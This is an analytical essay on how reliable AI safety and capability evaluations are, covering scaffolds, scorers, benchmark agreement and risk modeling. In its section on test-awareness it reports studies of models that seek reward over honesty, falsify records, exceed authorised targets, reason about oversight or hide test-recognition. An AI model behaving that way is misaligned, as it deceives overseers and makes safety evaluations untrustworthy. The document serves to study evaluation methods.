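Generalizability theory, introduced by Lee Cronbach and two colleagues in 1963, is a statistical method for estimating how much a score would change under other test conditions. It divides measurement error among its sources, called facets, such as the examiner, the day or the choice of questions, whereas ordinary reliability statistics usually treat all error as one quantity.

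In Gringras's study, the facets are scaffolds and benchmarks. Each part of the variation in scores is called a variance component. The model component, V(model), is the variance between models in their average safety across all scaffolds and benchmarks. The model × scaffold component measures how much the differences between models change from one scaffold to another. For example, Opus's lead over Llama 4 changes under map-reduce. The model × benchmark component does the same for benchmarks. The remaining variance combines three-way effects with chance.

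If every model takes S scaffolds and B benchmarks, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V(model) / [V(model) + V(model × scaffold) / S + V(model × benchmark) / B + V(rest) / (S × B)].

G runs from 0 to 1. It is the share of the variance in the models' average scores that reflects stable differences between them. Suppose the four components, in squared percentage points, are 7, 4, 68 and 40. These are illustrative values, but they come close to reproducing Gringras's results. With four scaffolds and four benchmarks,

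G = 7 / (7 + 4/4 + 68/4 + 40/16) = 7 / 27.5 ≈ 0.25.

Tripling the number of benchmarks would raise G to 0.48, while tripling the number of scaffolds would raise it only to 0.28, because the largest source of error is that different models do well on different benchmarks. Gringras estimates that using eight scaffolds and twelve benchmarks would raise G to 0.51.

Gringras's coefficient is 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.000 to 0.879. If this estimate is right, only a quarter of the variance in the five models' average safety scores would carry over to other scaffolds and benchmarks. But the interval is so wide that the average could be useless or very good, mainly because five models are too few to estimate how much models differ. The estimate also changes with the analysis. It is 0.58 without the sycophancy benchmark, 0.37 with a method that can include Gemini, and 0.00 if Gringras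 keeps some faulty records.

Nobody has shown that the average is reliable, though the result doesn't show that it is worthless. This gap in the evidence is still a serious objection to using the average in a release decision, because the developer should have to show that a score is good enough to rely on.

Individual benchmarks can be reliable even when G for the average across them is low. For the sycophancy table alone, the same method gives a model variance of about 117 and a remaining variance of about 43, so G for the average over four scaffolds is 117 / (117 + 43/4) ≈ 0.92. Leaving out Llama 4, whose scores are unusually low, still gives 0.84. These are rough estimates from five models or fewer, but they suggest that the main problem is combining bias, sycophancy, truthfulness and refusals in one number. A reliable average can still be a poor guide to a particular product. For example,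 Opus averages 44.7% but scores 32.2% under map-reduce.

G describes how well a test separates a particular group of models, so adding one very unsafe model could raise it without any change to the test. G also reflects only the differences between models, whereas whether a model reaches a pass mark depends on the level of its score, which changes with the difficulty of the benchmarks even if the models' order does not. The models averaged 90.8% on BBQ and 33.8% on sycophancy when asked directly, so whether a model's overall average passed 70% would depend heavily on how many questions of each kind the suite contained. A separate coefficient for pass-or-fail decisions counts these differences in difficulty as error, and can never be higher than G.

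Scaffolds can matter for individual models even when their average effect is small. Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explains only 0.5% of the variation in individual answers, compared with 15.1% for the choice of benchmark. The benchmark figure mostly reflects differences in difficulty between benchmarks. The scaffold figure reflects average effects, in which Opus's fall and Llama 4's rise on sycophancy largely cancel out.

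### GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3

Capability scores can change even more than safety scores. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, and its score depends on how efficiently a player solves them compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports a best score for the model of 62.7% in one harness (or scaffold) and 99.9% in another.

ARC Prize's standard harness gives every company's models the same minimal interface, and the model keeps only the notes it chooses to write down. The "Provider Adapter" uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises long histories (OpenAI calls this "compaction"). ARC Prize ran both setups at six levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much the model thinks before it acts.

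| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Astra's best scores with the Provider Adapter and in the standard harness come from different effort levels, but at maximum effort the Provider Adapter score is still 36 points higher. Even with no reasoning effort, Astra scored 34 points higher with the Provider Adapter than it did at maximum effort in the standard harness.

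OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) identifies a likely cause of GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also deleted the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the history, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, while producing about a sixth as much output.

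OpenAI recommends testing models with the settings that its products use. ARC Prize now publishes two scores, one to compare models under the same conditions and one to show how well a model does with its provider's own tools. A common harness makes it easier to attribute score differences to the models, but it suits some models better than others. For example, a model trained to rely on its earlier reasoning loses more when the harness discards that reasoning.

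The higher score is better evidence for a risk assessment because any developer who uses OpenAI's interface can use the adapter's features. The setup also affects the scores of other companies' models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC-AGI-3, then cleared every level in a harness that Nvidia built later.

Comparing scores from different harnesses can exaggerate progress. After Astra's launch, many reports compared its 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, but only Sol's score came from the standard harness. TNW, which had made this comparison itself, later pointed out that Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness, which is still a large improvement over Sol.

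### Curves over reasoning effort

In the GPT-5.6 system card, OpenAI began to plot performance against reasoning effort instead of giving a single score. Readers can look at the default setting if they are concerned about ordinary use, or at the highest if they are concerned about a determined attacker.

If the score is still rising at the highest effort tested, the model's peak is probably higher than any score measured. If the score has levelled off, more thinking alone is unlikely to raise it.

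But an effort curve varies only one part of the setup. In the standard harness, Astra's scores rise from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum, which might suggest that the main limit was reasoning time. The Provider Adapter's scores are nearly flat, which suggests that the main limit was memory instead. A full picture would require a curve for each serious scaffold.

The highest effort level may also be one that customers can't buy. TNW reports that after Astra's launch, OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's published score on ExploitBench, the test of browser exploits, from 5.5% to 11.5%. According to TNW, the higher score came from an effort level that OpenAI does not sell. The lower score is therefore closer to what a customer could get, although the higher one is closer to the model's peak.

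Higher reasoning effort does not always cost more. In the standard harness, Astra's run at maximum effort cost about half as much as its run with no reasoning effort. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that, at maximum effort, GPT-6.1 Sol scored one point below Astra on its general index and cost $0.72 per task, compared with $3.26 for Astra. An attacker on a fixed budget could therefore make about 4.5 attempts with GPT-6.1 Sol for each attempt with Astra. Plotting scores against total cost would show whether those extra attempts make up for the slightly weaker model.

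### What the model believes about the test

Even when two tests use the same tasks, tools and budget, a model may infer different things about whether it is being tested and what the test rewards.

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) reports that six OpenAI models, acting as agents, all handled warnings, restrictions and obstacles worse in safety tests than in similar situations in real use. This is the opposite of the common worry that models behave better when they think someone is testing them. The gap was largest for the models that most often stated a wrong theory of what the test was for.

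Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the model. Saying that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Stating the test's correct objective changed the score substantially, and stating an incorrect objective changed it substantially in the opposite direction. Evaluators therefore need to consider what information a model has about the objective, as well as whether it can detect that it is being tested. A test that states the correct objective measures whether a model can behave safely when told what the testers want. The result is close to a peak score for good behaviour. Deployed performance has to be measured without the hint, because real tasks don't come with one.

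Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, altered a model's beliefs through training. They wrote fictional articles and textbooks that described what the model's grader rewards, then trained two copies of the same model on opposite versions. One copy learned that the grader rewards honesty while OpenAI's leadership wants the task completed at any cost. The other learned the reverse. The "grader gap" is

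share of honest behaviour when the grader rewards honesty − share of honest behaviour when the leadership wants honesty.

If one copy were honest in 80% of cases and the other in 30%, the gap would be 50 percentage points. A gap of zero would mean that the model follows neither authority more than the other, and a negative gap that it follows the leadership more. Using opposed authorities helps to rule out that the articles simply drew the model's attention to honesty.

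The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from before its safety training. In one test, the model had to promise not to use a restricted tool that it needed for the task. In another, it faced penalties unless it falsified records. In both tests, the gap between how the model behaved when it expected a reward for honesty and how it behaved when it expected the opposite was small early in training and large later. A high honesty score from the later version might therefore reflect only the model's expectation that the grader would reward honesty. The result doesn't show that the released o3 behaved this way, but the same method could put a range on an honesty score by measuring the model's behavior under each expectation.

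Testers can't simply read a model's beliefs from its written reasoning. In a study of o3's training, OpenAI found that explicit remarks about being in an alignment test rose from 2% to 20.6% of cases in such tests. It also measured "metagaming", a broader category covering any reasoning about grading or oversight outside the scenario. In the record-falsification test, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases late in the phase of training it studied to 2.7% in the released model, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had stopped writing down its thoughts about oversight.

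The same ambiguity affects comparisons between models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned being tested far less often than GPT-5.5. Sol may have been worse at recognising tests, or it may have recognised them without saying so.

Making tests more realistic is one remedy. Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026), in *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, built a scaffold that imitates Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, and gave it tasks based on AISI staff's own use of that tool. Claude models then tried to distinguish the transcripts from real ones. The best model was right 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

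Even in the realistic scaffold, the models still found tests of research sabotage more test-like than real use. Souly and colleagues distinguish suspicion caused by an unrealistic environment, such as implausible tool outputs, from suspicion caused by the task. A better scaffold can fix the environment, but an opportunity to sabotage safety research at an AI company is unusual even in real use. Suspicion caused by the task undermines the test less if real opportunities would make the model equally suspicious.

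Even the measured rate of suspicion depends on which attempts testers count. AISI's software lets a second model rewind the conversation and try another approach when the tested model voices suspicion. If the tested model voices suspicion in an earlier attempt but not in the final one, the test counts as showing awareness only if testers look at all the attempts.

These problems matter for a striking safety result from 2026. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Astra may be much better behaved, or it may be better at recognising what such a test is for. OpenAI acknowledges that models' awareness of being tested limits what its alignment results show. It also ran a simulation based on more than 54,000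 internal coding tasks, in which Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. The two results don't conflict, because the simulation covers a wider range of misbehaviour, but the simulation is probably the better guide to how much Astra's behaviour has improved in everyday use.

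## Whether different safety suites agree

The two tests of GPT-6 Astra gave different results, although one company ran both. Suites from different organisations could disagree even more, since each uses its own prompts, scorers and definition of harm. Two suites that rank models in the same order may both be measuring safety, or both may be measuring something else, such as how readily a model refuses. If their rankings differ, one suite may be faulty, or they may measure different properties under the same name.

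### Campbell and Fiske's test

In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the multitrait-multimethod matrix to tell such cases apart. Researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods, then tabulate the correlations between all the scores. For safety benchmarks, the traits are kinds of harm and the methods are the benchmarks. The correlations in this table are invented.

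| | Fraud, benchmark X | Privacy, benchmark X | Fraud, benchmark Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy, benchmark X | 0.60 | | |
| Fraud, benchmark Y | 0.80 | 0.45 | |
| Privacy, benchmark Y | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.65 |

The fraud scores from X and Y correlate at 0.80, which is higher than the correlation between fraud and privacy scores within X (0.60) or within Y (0.65). Fraud therefore passes the test, meaning that a model's fraud score depends more on how it handles fraud than on which benchmark is used.

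Benchmarks X and Y agree poorly on privacy. A model's privacy score on X correlates more strongly with its fraud score on X (0.60) than with its privacy score on Y (0.30). The privacy scores must largely reflect something peculiar to each benchmark, such as a lenient judge or unusually blunt prompts. Psychologists call variation from such sources method variance.

A narrow failure is hard to interpret, because two harms can be closely related in reality. If safety training made models refuse every kind of harmful request equally often, a benchmark's fraud and privacy scores would be almost identical, and even an excellent fraud test could not pass. A wide failure is more informative, because it means two scores with the same label disagree.

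### Five prompt sets and five scorers

Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, applied this test to five benchmarks: HarmEval, HEx-PHI, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and ForbiddenQuestions. All five take their harm categories from AI companies' usage policies, so one might expect them to agree.

The researchers split each benchmark into its prompts and its scorer, then scored every prompt set with every scorer, which gives 25 combinations. They tested 13 open models: four standard chat models, three "abliterated" models (versions altered to remove refusals) and six models that other developers had fine-tuned, some for finance or medicine. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers scored that answer, so differences between scorers on a prompt set can't come from randomness in the models' answers.

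With its own scorer, the ForbiddenQuestions prompt set had an unsafe rate of 97%. The other scorers gave the same answers far lower rates.

| Scorer | What it looks for | Unsafe rate on ForbiddenQuestions prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ForbiddenQuestions | Any level of answer | 97% |
| StrongREJECT | A specific and convincing answer | 45% |
| HarmEval | An ethical concern | 35% |
| HEx-PHI | Compliance that violates policy (4 or 5 out of 5) | 29% |
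| JailbreakBench | Specific harmful details | 12% |

Published scores don't show which suite's scorer is harsher, because each suite normally uses different prompts. StrongREJECT's scorer is harsher than HarmEval's on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts, even though HarmEval has the higher unsafe rate when each suite uses its own prompts (57% versus 21%).

Across the whole experiment, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The median standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points across scorers and 9.9 across prompt sets. But the evidence that scorers matter more is weak. The scorer had the larger effect for only eight of the 13 models, and a fair coin lands heads at least eight times in 13 tosses 29% of the time. A test that also considers the size of each difference gives a one-sided p-value of 0.05, and Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison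 suggestive. It is safer to conclude that the scorer matters about as much as the prompts, an effect larger than most published scores account for.

Some scorers gave steadier results than others when the prompts changed. The standard deviation of unsafe rates across prompt sets was 0.056 for JailbreakBench's scorer and 0.142 for StrongREJECT's. Khan and Hadfield-Menell attribute the steadier results to strict thresholds and explicit rubrics. That is plausible, but if a scorer rarely marks anything unsafe, its unsafe rate also has less room to vary. The ForbiddenQuestions scorer is steady too, because it marks nearly everything unsafe, which also makes it useless for comparing models.

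The researchers left that scorer out when they ranked the models. Google's Gemma 2 was among the three safest models in every remaining combination of prompts and scorer, and two of the abliterated models were always among the four least safe. The order in between was much less stable. WiroAI-Finance, a model fine-tuned for finance, moved across nine of the 13 positions depending on the combination, and another finance model and a medical model each moved across six. A bank choosing between finance models would therefore be comparing models whose ranks are among the least certain.

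The four standard models have 7 to 9 billion parameters, far fewer than frontier models. Larger models may refuse more clearly, which would make scorers agree more. But they may also give more partial answers and refusals with long explanations, which were the hardest responses for scorers to classify. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of scorer can change a safety score drastically, but it doesn't measure how much that choice changes the scores of frontier models.

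### Agreement on fraud but not on privacy

For each of ten categories of harm, Khan and Hadfield-Menell calculated how well different benchmarks agreed on the ranking of models, and how well each benchmark's ranking for that harm matched its own rankings for other harms.

| Harm | Same harm, different benchmarks | Different harms, same benchmark | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud and deception | 0.842 | 0.813 | +0.029 |
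| Adult content | 0.849 | 0.843 | +0.006 |
| Physical harm | 0.803 | 0.797 | +0.006 |
| Economic harm | 0.812 | 0.809 | +0.003 |
| Illegal activity | 0.778 | 0.804 | −0.026 |
| Malware | 0.782 | 0.809 | −0.027 |
| Financial advice | 0.630 | 0.659 | −0.029 |
| Hate, harassment and violence | 0.387 | 0.719 | −0.332 |
| Political campaigning | 0.372 | 0.759 | −0.387 |
| Privacy | 0.290 | 0.685 | −0.395 |

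Four categories narrowly pass Campbell and Fiske's test. With 13 models, a single correlation of 0.84 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.95. Each figure in the table averages several correlations, but they all come from the same 13 models, so a difference of 0.03 in either direction means little. The test therefore doesn't meaningfully distinguish fraud, which narrowly passes, from malware, which narrowly fails.

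Category scores within each benchmark are also very highly correlated, at around 0.8 for most categories. A model's fraud score on one of these benchmarks therefore measures little more than how often it complies with harmful requests in general. Including abliterated models probably raises these correlations, because a model that has lost its refusals will do badly in every category.

The gap between the last three categories and the rest is much too large to dismiss in this way. If scores roughly follow a bell curve, a rank correlation of 0.842 means that two benchmarks rank a random pair of models in opposite orders about 17% of the time. For privacy, the figure is about 40%, compared with 50% by chance.

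Khan and Hadfield-Menell read the prompts on which scorers disagreed most. Some were about how surveillance cameras or data breaches can expose private information. A scorer that penalises any substantive explanation marks a general answer as unsafe, while one that penalises only usable instructions does not. Other prompts were about how a person might react to the secret collection of information about their mental health, and scorers differed on whether reflecting on such a scenario was unsafe. Models often refused prompts about politics and race but then explained the issue, and a rubric that covers any ethical concern could flag the explanation.

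The prompts may also contribute to the disagreement. The researchers matched categories by name, so two benchmarks' "privacy" prompts could concern different behaviour. Using one scorer for the responses to all the privacy prompts and comparing the rankings again would show how much of the disagreement comes from the prompts. Until then, a claim that one model protects privacy better than another needs to name the benchmark.

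### Three dimensions in eight benchmarks

In a larger study, *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) looked for the hidden variables behind safety scores. They collected answers from 192 models to eight benchmarks with 5,255 questions. The models ranged from about one billion to a trillion parameters and included versions of GPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok.

The researchers used item response theory to estimate each model's ability on each benchmark, then ran a factor analysis on the 134 models with complete data. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models, two explained 69% and three explained 77%. They named each of the three factors after the benchmarks grouped under it.

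| Factor | Benchmarks | Type of scorer |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, with OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | A text-similarity model and a classifier |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | Matching of set phrases |

Some of these benchmarks are largely redundant. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench both test whether models refuse harmful requests, and their estimates of model ability correlate at 0.89. Most questions within a benchmark also add little to the ranking. On each of HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, about ten questions, chosen one at a time according to the model's earlier answers, produced rankings that correlated at 0.92 to 0.94 with those from the full benchmark.

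Scores on some other benchmarks are negatively correlated. OR-Bench-Hard, which gives higher scores for answering harmless requests that look harmful, has correlations between −0.67 and −0.77 with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench. Models that refuse more of the harmful requests tend to refuse more of the harmless ones too. AHB, which tests refusals of harmful requests in unusual literary styles, has a correlation of −0.56 with TruthfulQA.

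The evidence for more than one factor is stronger than the evidence for exactly three. Some statistical criteria favour two factors, and Fonseca Rivera and colleagues treat only the finding of "at least two" as robust. Two of their three factors are also based on only two benchmarks each.

The groups match the types of scorer exactly, as the last column shows, but they follow the benchmarks' stated subjects less closely. Do-Not-Answer and AdvBench both test refusal of harmful requests, yet neither is in the refusal group. Given the crossed experiment, some of the apparent difference between kinds of safety could be method variance from the scorers. Scoring all the responses with one language-model judge would test this. However, a shared type of scorer can't easily explain why OR-Bench-Hard scores run opposite to HarmBench scores, so that result probably reflects a real trade-off in how models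 behave.

### How an average double-counts and cancels

Suppose a suite averages HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard, and a model scores 70 on each. Its developer then trains it to refuse more. Its scores on the first two rise to 90, but its OR-Bench-Hard score falls to 45. The average rises to (90 + 90 + 45) / 3 = 75, so the model appears safer.

HarmBench and SORRY-Bench measure nearly the same tendency, so the suite counts the improvement twice and the loss once. If it counted them as one benchmark, the average would fall from 70 to (90 + 45) / 2 = 67.5. So the developer could report either an improvement or a decline from the same responses.

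If the OR-Bench-Hard score falls to 30 instead of 45, the original average is (90 + 90 + 30) / 3 = 70, the same as before the training. The model now refuses 70% of the harmless requests, up from 30%, and complies with far fewer harmful ones, but the suite's overall score is unchanged.

The data from real models have the same problem. The three correlations between these benchmarks average −0.18, but they average 0.78 if the OR-Bench-Hard score is reversed so that higher means more refusals. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also checked how well 25 questions could reproduce the ranking of models by the combined score. The correlation was 0.79 for the ordinary average and 0.96 for the average with OR-Bench-Hard reversed. For the plain average of all eight benchmarks, the correlations between the benchmarks average only 0.10.

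Reversing a score makes the average more coherent but not a better measure of safety. The reversed version measures strictness, so a model that refuses everything gets the highest score. The ordinary average has some merit, because a model can score well on both kinds of test only by telling harmful requests from harmless ones. If the tester wants to measure that ability, cancelling out strictness is reasonable. But then the two kinds of test should have equal weight, and the result should not be called a measure of how well a model resists misuse. Reporting the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests separately avoids the problem.

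### Whether HarmBench measures one kind of refusal

HELM Safety, a Stanford suite, combines HarmBench and four other benchmarks into one score. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) asked in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* whether the suite measures a single tendency to refuse harmful requests. They followed Borsboom's requirement that a test can measure an attribute only if the attribute exists.

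Four of the five benchmarks seemed to measure this tendency. On three of them, the average model passed 92% to 94% of the items, so scores barely differed between models. HarmBench, averaging 67%, was the only one with enough variation to analyse. The suite's evidence about which models refuse better therefore comes mostly from HarmBench.

HarmBench contains three types of request, represented in the HELM data by 199 direct harmful requests, 99 requests placed in a longer context and 100 requests to reproduce copyrighted text. If one tendency explained a model's responses to all three types, the model's position on a single scale and the difficulty of each item should predict which items it passes. Stewart and colleagues fitted such a scale to 80% of the responses from 81 models and predicted the remaining 20%. They then tried separate scales for the three types.

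The separate scales predicted better in all five random splits. Log-loss, a measure of prediction error, fell from 0.322 for the best single scale to 0.258. This means the typical probability the predictions gave to the actual outcome rose from about 72% to 77%.

Copyright accounts for much of the disagreement. Scores on direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.785, but copyright scores correlate with them at only 0.451 and 0.603. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorised it. A model that wasn't trained on a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

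Without the copyright items, separate scales for direct and contextual requests still predicted better than a single scale in every split, but log-loss fell only from 0.293 to 0.278. This means the typical probability given to the observed outcome rose from about 75% to 76%. A single score for refusing harmful requests would probably be good enough for many purposes if HELM reported copyright separately.

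The audit also compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models. When Stewart and colleagues matched models on overall HarmBench ability, the two companies' models differed more than expected by chance on 13 items. Only one such item remained when they matched models separately within each type of request. If an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model have the same overall score, but one is better at refusing copyright requests and the other at refusing direct ones, they will differ on particular items even if there is no other difference between the two companies' models.

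The narrower matching may also have hidden real differences, because it uses the same items it then tests. The analysis applies only to HELM's version of HarmBench, in which two AI judges rate each response. Stewart and colleagues counted a response as safe only if both judges gave it a perfect mark. A different scorer could change the number of dimensions as well as the scores.

### Safety scores and general ability

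Safety benchmarks could also agree because they all partly measure how capable a model is. Ren, Basart and colleagues found in *Safetywashing* (2024) that scores on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with general capability, so a developer could present an ordinary improvement in capability as progress in safety.

Later work supports the worry for some benchmarks but not for safety scores as a whole. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) built BenchMIRT, a method that estimates which underlying abilities are most closely associated with answering each question correctly. It extends item response theory to several abilities, so a question can depend on more than one. According to Plushcap's *BenchMIRT*, a summary of the announcement, Ai2 used results from 100 models on more than 34,000 questions in 16 benchmarks. The analysis found that safety and general reasoning were the two dominant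 dimensions, although its input didn't specify which benchmarks were meant to test which.

There would be no separate safety dimension if safety scores measured only capability, but individual safety benchmarks can still depend on both. SnipVote's *BenchMIRT* (2026), a digest written by AI models, reports that BBQ, a test of social bias, and WildJailbreak, a test built from jailbreak prompts, both do. The BBQ finding agrees with Desai and colleagues' comparison of benchmark rankings. The WildJailbreak claim is plausible, since a model may need to reason well to recognize a disguised request, but it needs better support than an AI-written digest.

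In Fonseca Rivera and colleagues' study, the factors for refusal strictness and truthfulness are almost uncorrelated (0.01), which further limits how far capability can explain safety scores. If two variables are uncorrelated, the squares of their correlations with any third variable can't add up to more than 1, so strictness and truthfulness can't both correlate with general capability at much more than 0.71. At least one must depend substantially on something else.

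A correlation between capability and a safety score doesn't show that capability causes the score. In the HarmBench audit, closed models averaged 0.776 and open ones 0.507. Closed models tend to be more capable, but their developers may also do more safety training, and the averages can't separate the two explanations.

A safety score can still be useful if capability raises it. A hospital that wants a truthful model has no reason to care whether the truthfulness comes from special training or greater knowledge. The correlation between capability and safety scores matters when a developer claims that its safety work succeeded. Suppose models with a general score of 60 average 75 on a safety benchmark, and those with a general score of 80 average 85. A new model that scores 80 and 85 is safer by this measure than its predecessor at 60 and 75, but no safer than the average model of its capability.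 Its developer would need a safety score well above 85 to show that its safety methods worked better than those used on comparable models.

### Whether rankings are steadier than scores

Researchers who defend benchmarks often concede that absolute scores are unreliable and rely on rankings instead. The computer scientist Moritz Hardt gives historical evidence for this approach in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Image-recognition models that did well on ImageNet, the leading benchmark of the 2010s, also did well on many other datasets. Researchers later built ImageNot, a dataset designed to be as unlike ImageNet as possible apart from its size. The main models of that era, trained from scratch on ImageNot, ranked in the same order as they had on ImageNet.

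Scores were much less stable than rankings. Koyejo's *Compass and certificate* describes an experiment in which researchers collected new test images for ImageNet. Models' accuracy was 11 to 14 percentage points lower on the new images, but their order hardly changed. Koyejo compares benchmarks to a compass because they can point in the right direction even if they can't certify that a system is ready for use.

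Hardt does not extend this defence to modern language models. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that he considers benchmarks fundamentally broken but fixable. One problem is that language models train on different data, so a worse model may rank higher because it had more practice on similar questions. Hardt's remedy is to give every model the same practice before the test. This makes sense for measuring capabilities, but practice for a refusal test would train the models to refuse, and the scores would no longer describe the models people use.

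Another problem is that a suite has to combine many rankings into one, and the combined order of two models can depend on a third. Suppose a suite has five benchmarks and adds up each model's ranks, with the lowest total winning. Model A beats model B on three benchmarks and loses on two, so A wins with a total of 7 to B's 8. Now suppose the suite adds a weak model, C, which comes last on the first three benchmarks but between B and A on the other two. A drops from second to third on those two, which raises its total to 9. B's total is still 8, so B now wins, although neither A nor B has changed.

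Evidence from safety benchmarks fits a narrower version of the defence. In the crossed experiment, the same models ranked safest and least safe even though the unsafe rates changed severalfold. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench also rank models similarly. Their correlation of 0.89 implies that they order about 15% of model pairs oppositely, if abilities are roughly normally distributed.

Rankings were unstable where the models were closer together or the tests differed more in what they measured. The fine-tuned models moved by up to nine places, and the benchmarks' rankings on privacy barely agreed. By the same calculation, HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard would put roughly three-quarters of model pairs in opposite orders. Two safety benchmarks may reward opposite behaviour, whereas ImageNet and its successors all tested whether a model could recognise what was in a picture. Gringras's estimate of how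 well average safety scores generalize is also low, though very uncertain.

Frontier models from competing developers probably resemble the middle of the crossed experiment more than its extremes, because all of them have had extensive safety training and none has had its refusals removed. A ranking that reliably separates Gemma 2 from an abliterated model may not separate two leading models whose scores differ by a few points.

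Even a stable ranking wouldn't show whether the best model is safe enough. Suppose a regulator allowed an unsafe rate of at most 20% on the ForbiddenQuestions prompts. The 13 models' average would meet the limit with JailbreakBench's scorer (12%) and exceed it with each of the other four. Khan and Hadfield-Menell point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, but that such rules leave developers considerable freedom to choose the prompts, scorer and threshold. A developer could use that freedom to meet the limit by changing the scorer, without changing its model or rank.

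## From a test score to an estimate of harm

A legal limit on unsafe responses would be easier to justify if regulators knew how much harm a given rate of them causes. An estimate of harm in natural units, such as deaths or dollars per year, needs four things: a scenario for how the harm comes about, the number of people or uses that could start it, the probability that an attempt succeeds, and the loss when one does. In the SaferAI paper *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025) calculate risk by multiplying the last three. They point to aviation, where US rules require failures that would prevent safe flight to occur less than once in a billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of continuous flight.

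A benchmark score is at best evidence about one of these ingredients, the probability of success.

### A system with a crash record

All four can be observed for Waymo's driverless taxis. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, and Waymo reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers. At those rates, the cars had about 182 injury crashes, 82% fewer than the roughly 1,023 that human drivers would have had over the same distance.

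Waymo calculates the human rate from police records and traffic data from the same cities, leaving out freeways and giving more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the rate because people fail to report about 32% of injury crashes. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 (3.77 × 0.68) and the reduction would be 74%, so the cars would still have an advantage, but a smaller one.

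The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an independent research body, compared about 50 million driverless miles with human driving. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 81% fewer injury crashes for the driverless cars. The researchers first had to decide what counts as a crash. Companies had reported 736 crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, but a person would probably have reported only 22% of them to the police. Comparing all 736 with human police reports would have overstated the driverless crash rate more than fourfold.

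Even this record has little data on the worst outcomes. Waymo's 95% reduction in crashes with serious injuries or deaths is based on about three crashes, where human drivers would have had nearly 60.

Attacks with frontier models have no comparable record. Murray and colleagues point out that the lack of recent biological attacks puts an upper limit on past risk, but the limit is loose. Ten years without an attack are compatible, at 95% confidence, with an annual risk of up to 26% (1 − 0.05^(1/10)), and they show little about what the next model will make possible.

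### From benchmark tasks to dollars

SaferAI's answer to the lack of data is to estimate each ingredient separately. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, do this for nine scenarios, which range from hobbyists' phishing emails to espionage by states. Each scenario has the same formula:

expected annual damage = attackers × attempts per attacker per year × probability of success × damage per successful attack.

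The researchers begin with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no significant help. One scenario is ransomware against small and medium-sized businesses, in which criminals lock a company's files and demand payment. From industry surveys, government reports and expert review, they estimate 10 criminal groups, 200 attacks per group a year, a 6.4% chance of success and a loss of about $0.8 million per successful attack. The estimated total loss is 10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year.

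The 6.4% is the product of the estimated chances of success for each step of the attack, because in the model an attack succeeds only if every step does. Nine of the steps in this scenario can fail, and their estimated chances of success range from 50% to 90%. Small errors in these estimates compound. If each of the nine were 10% too high, the product would be 2.4 times what it should be (1.1⁹).

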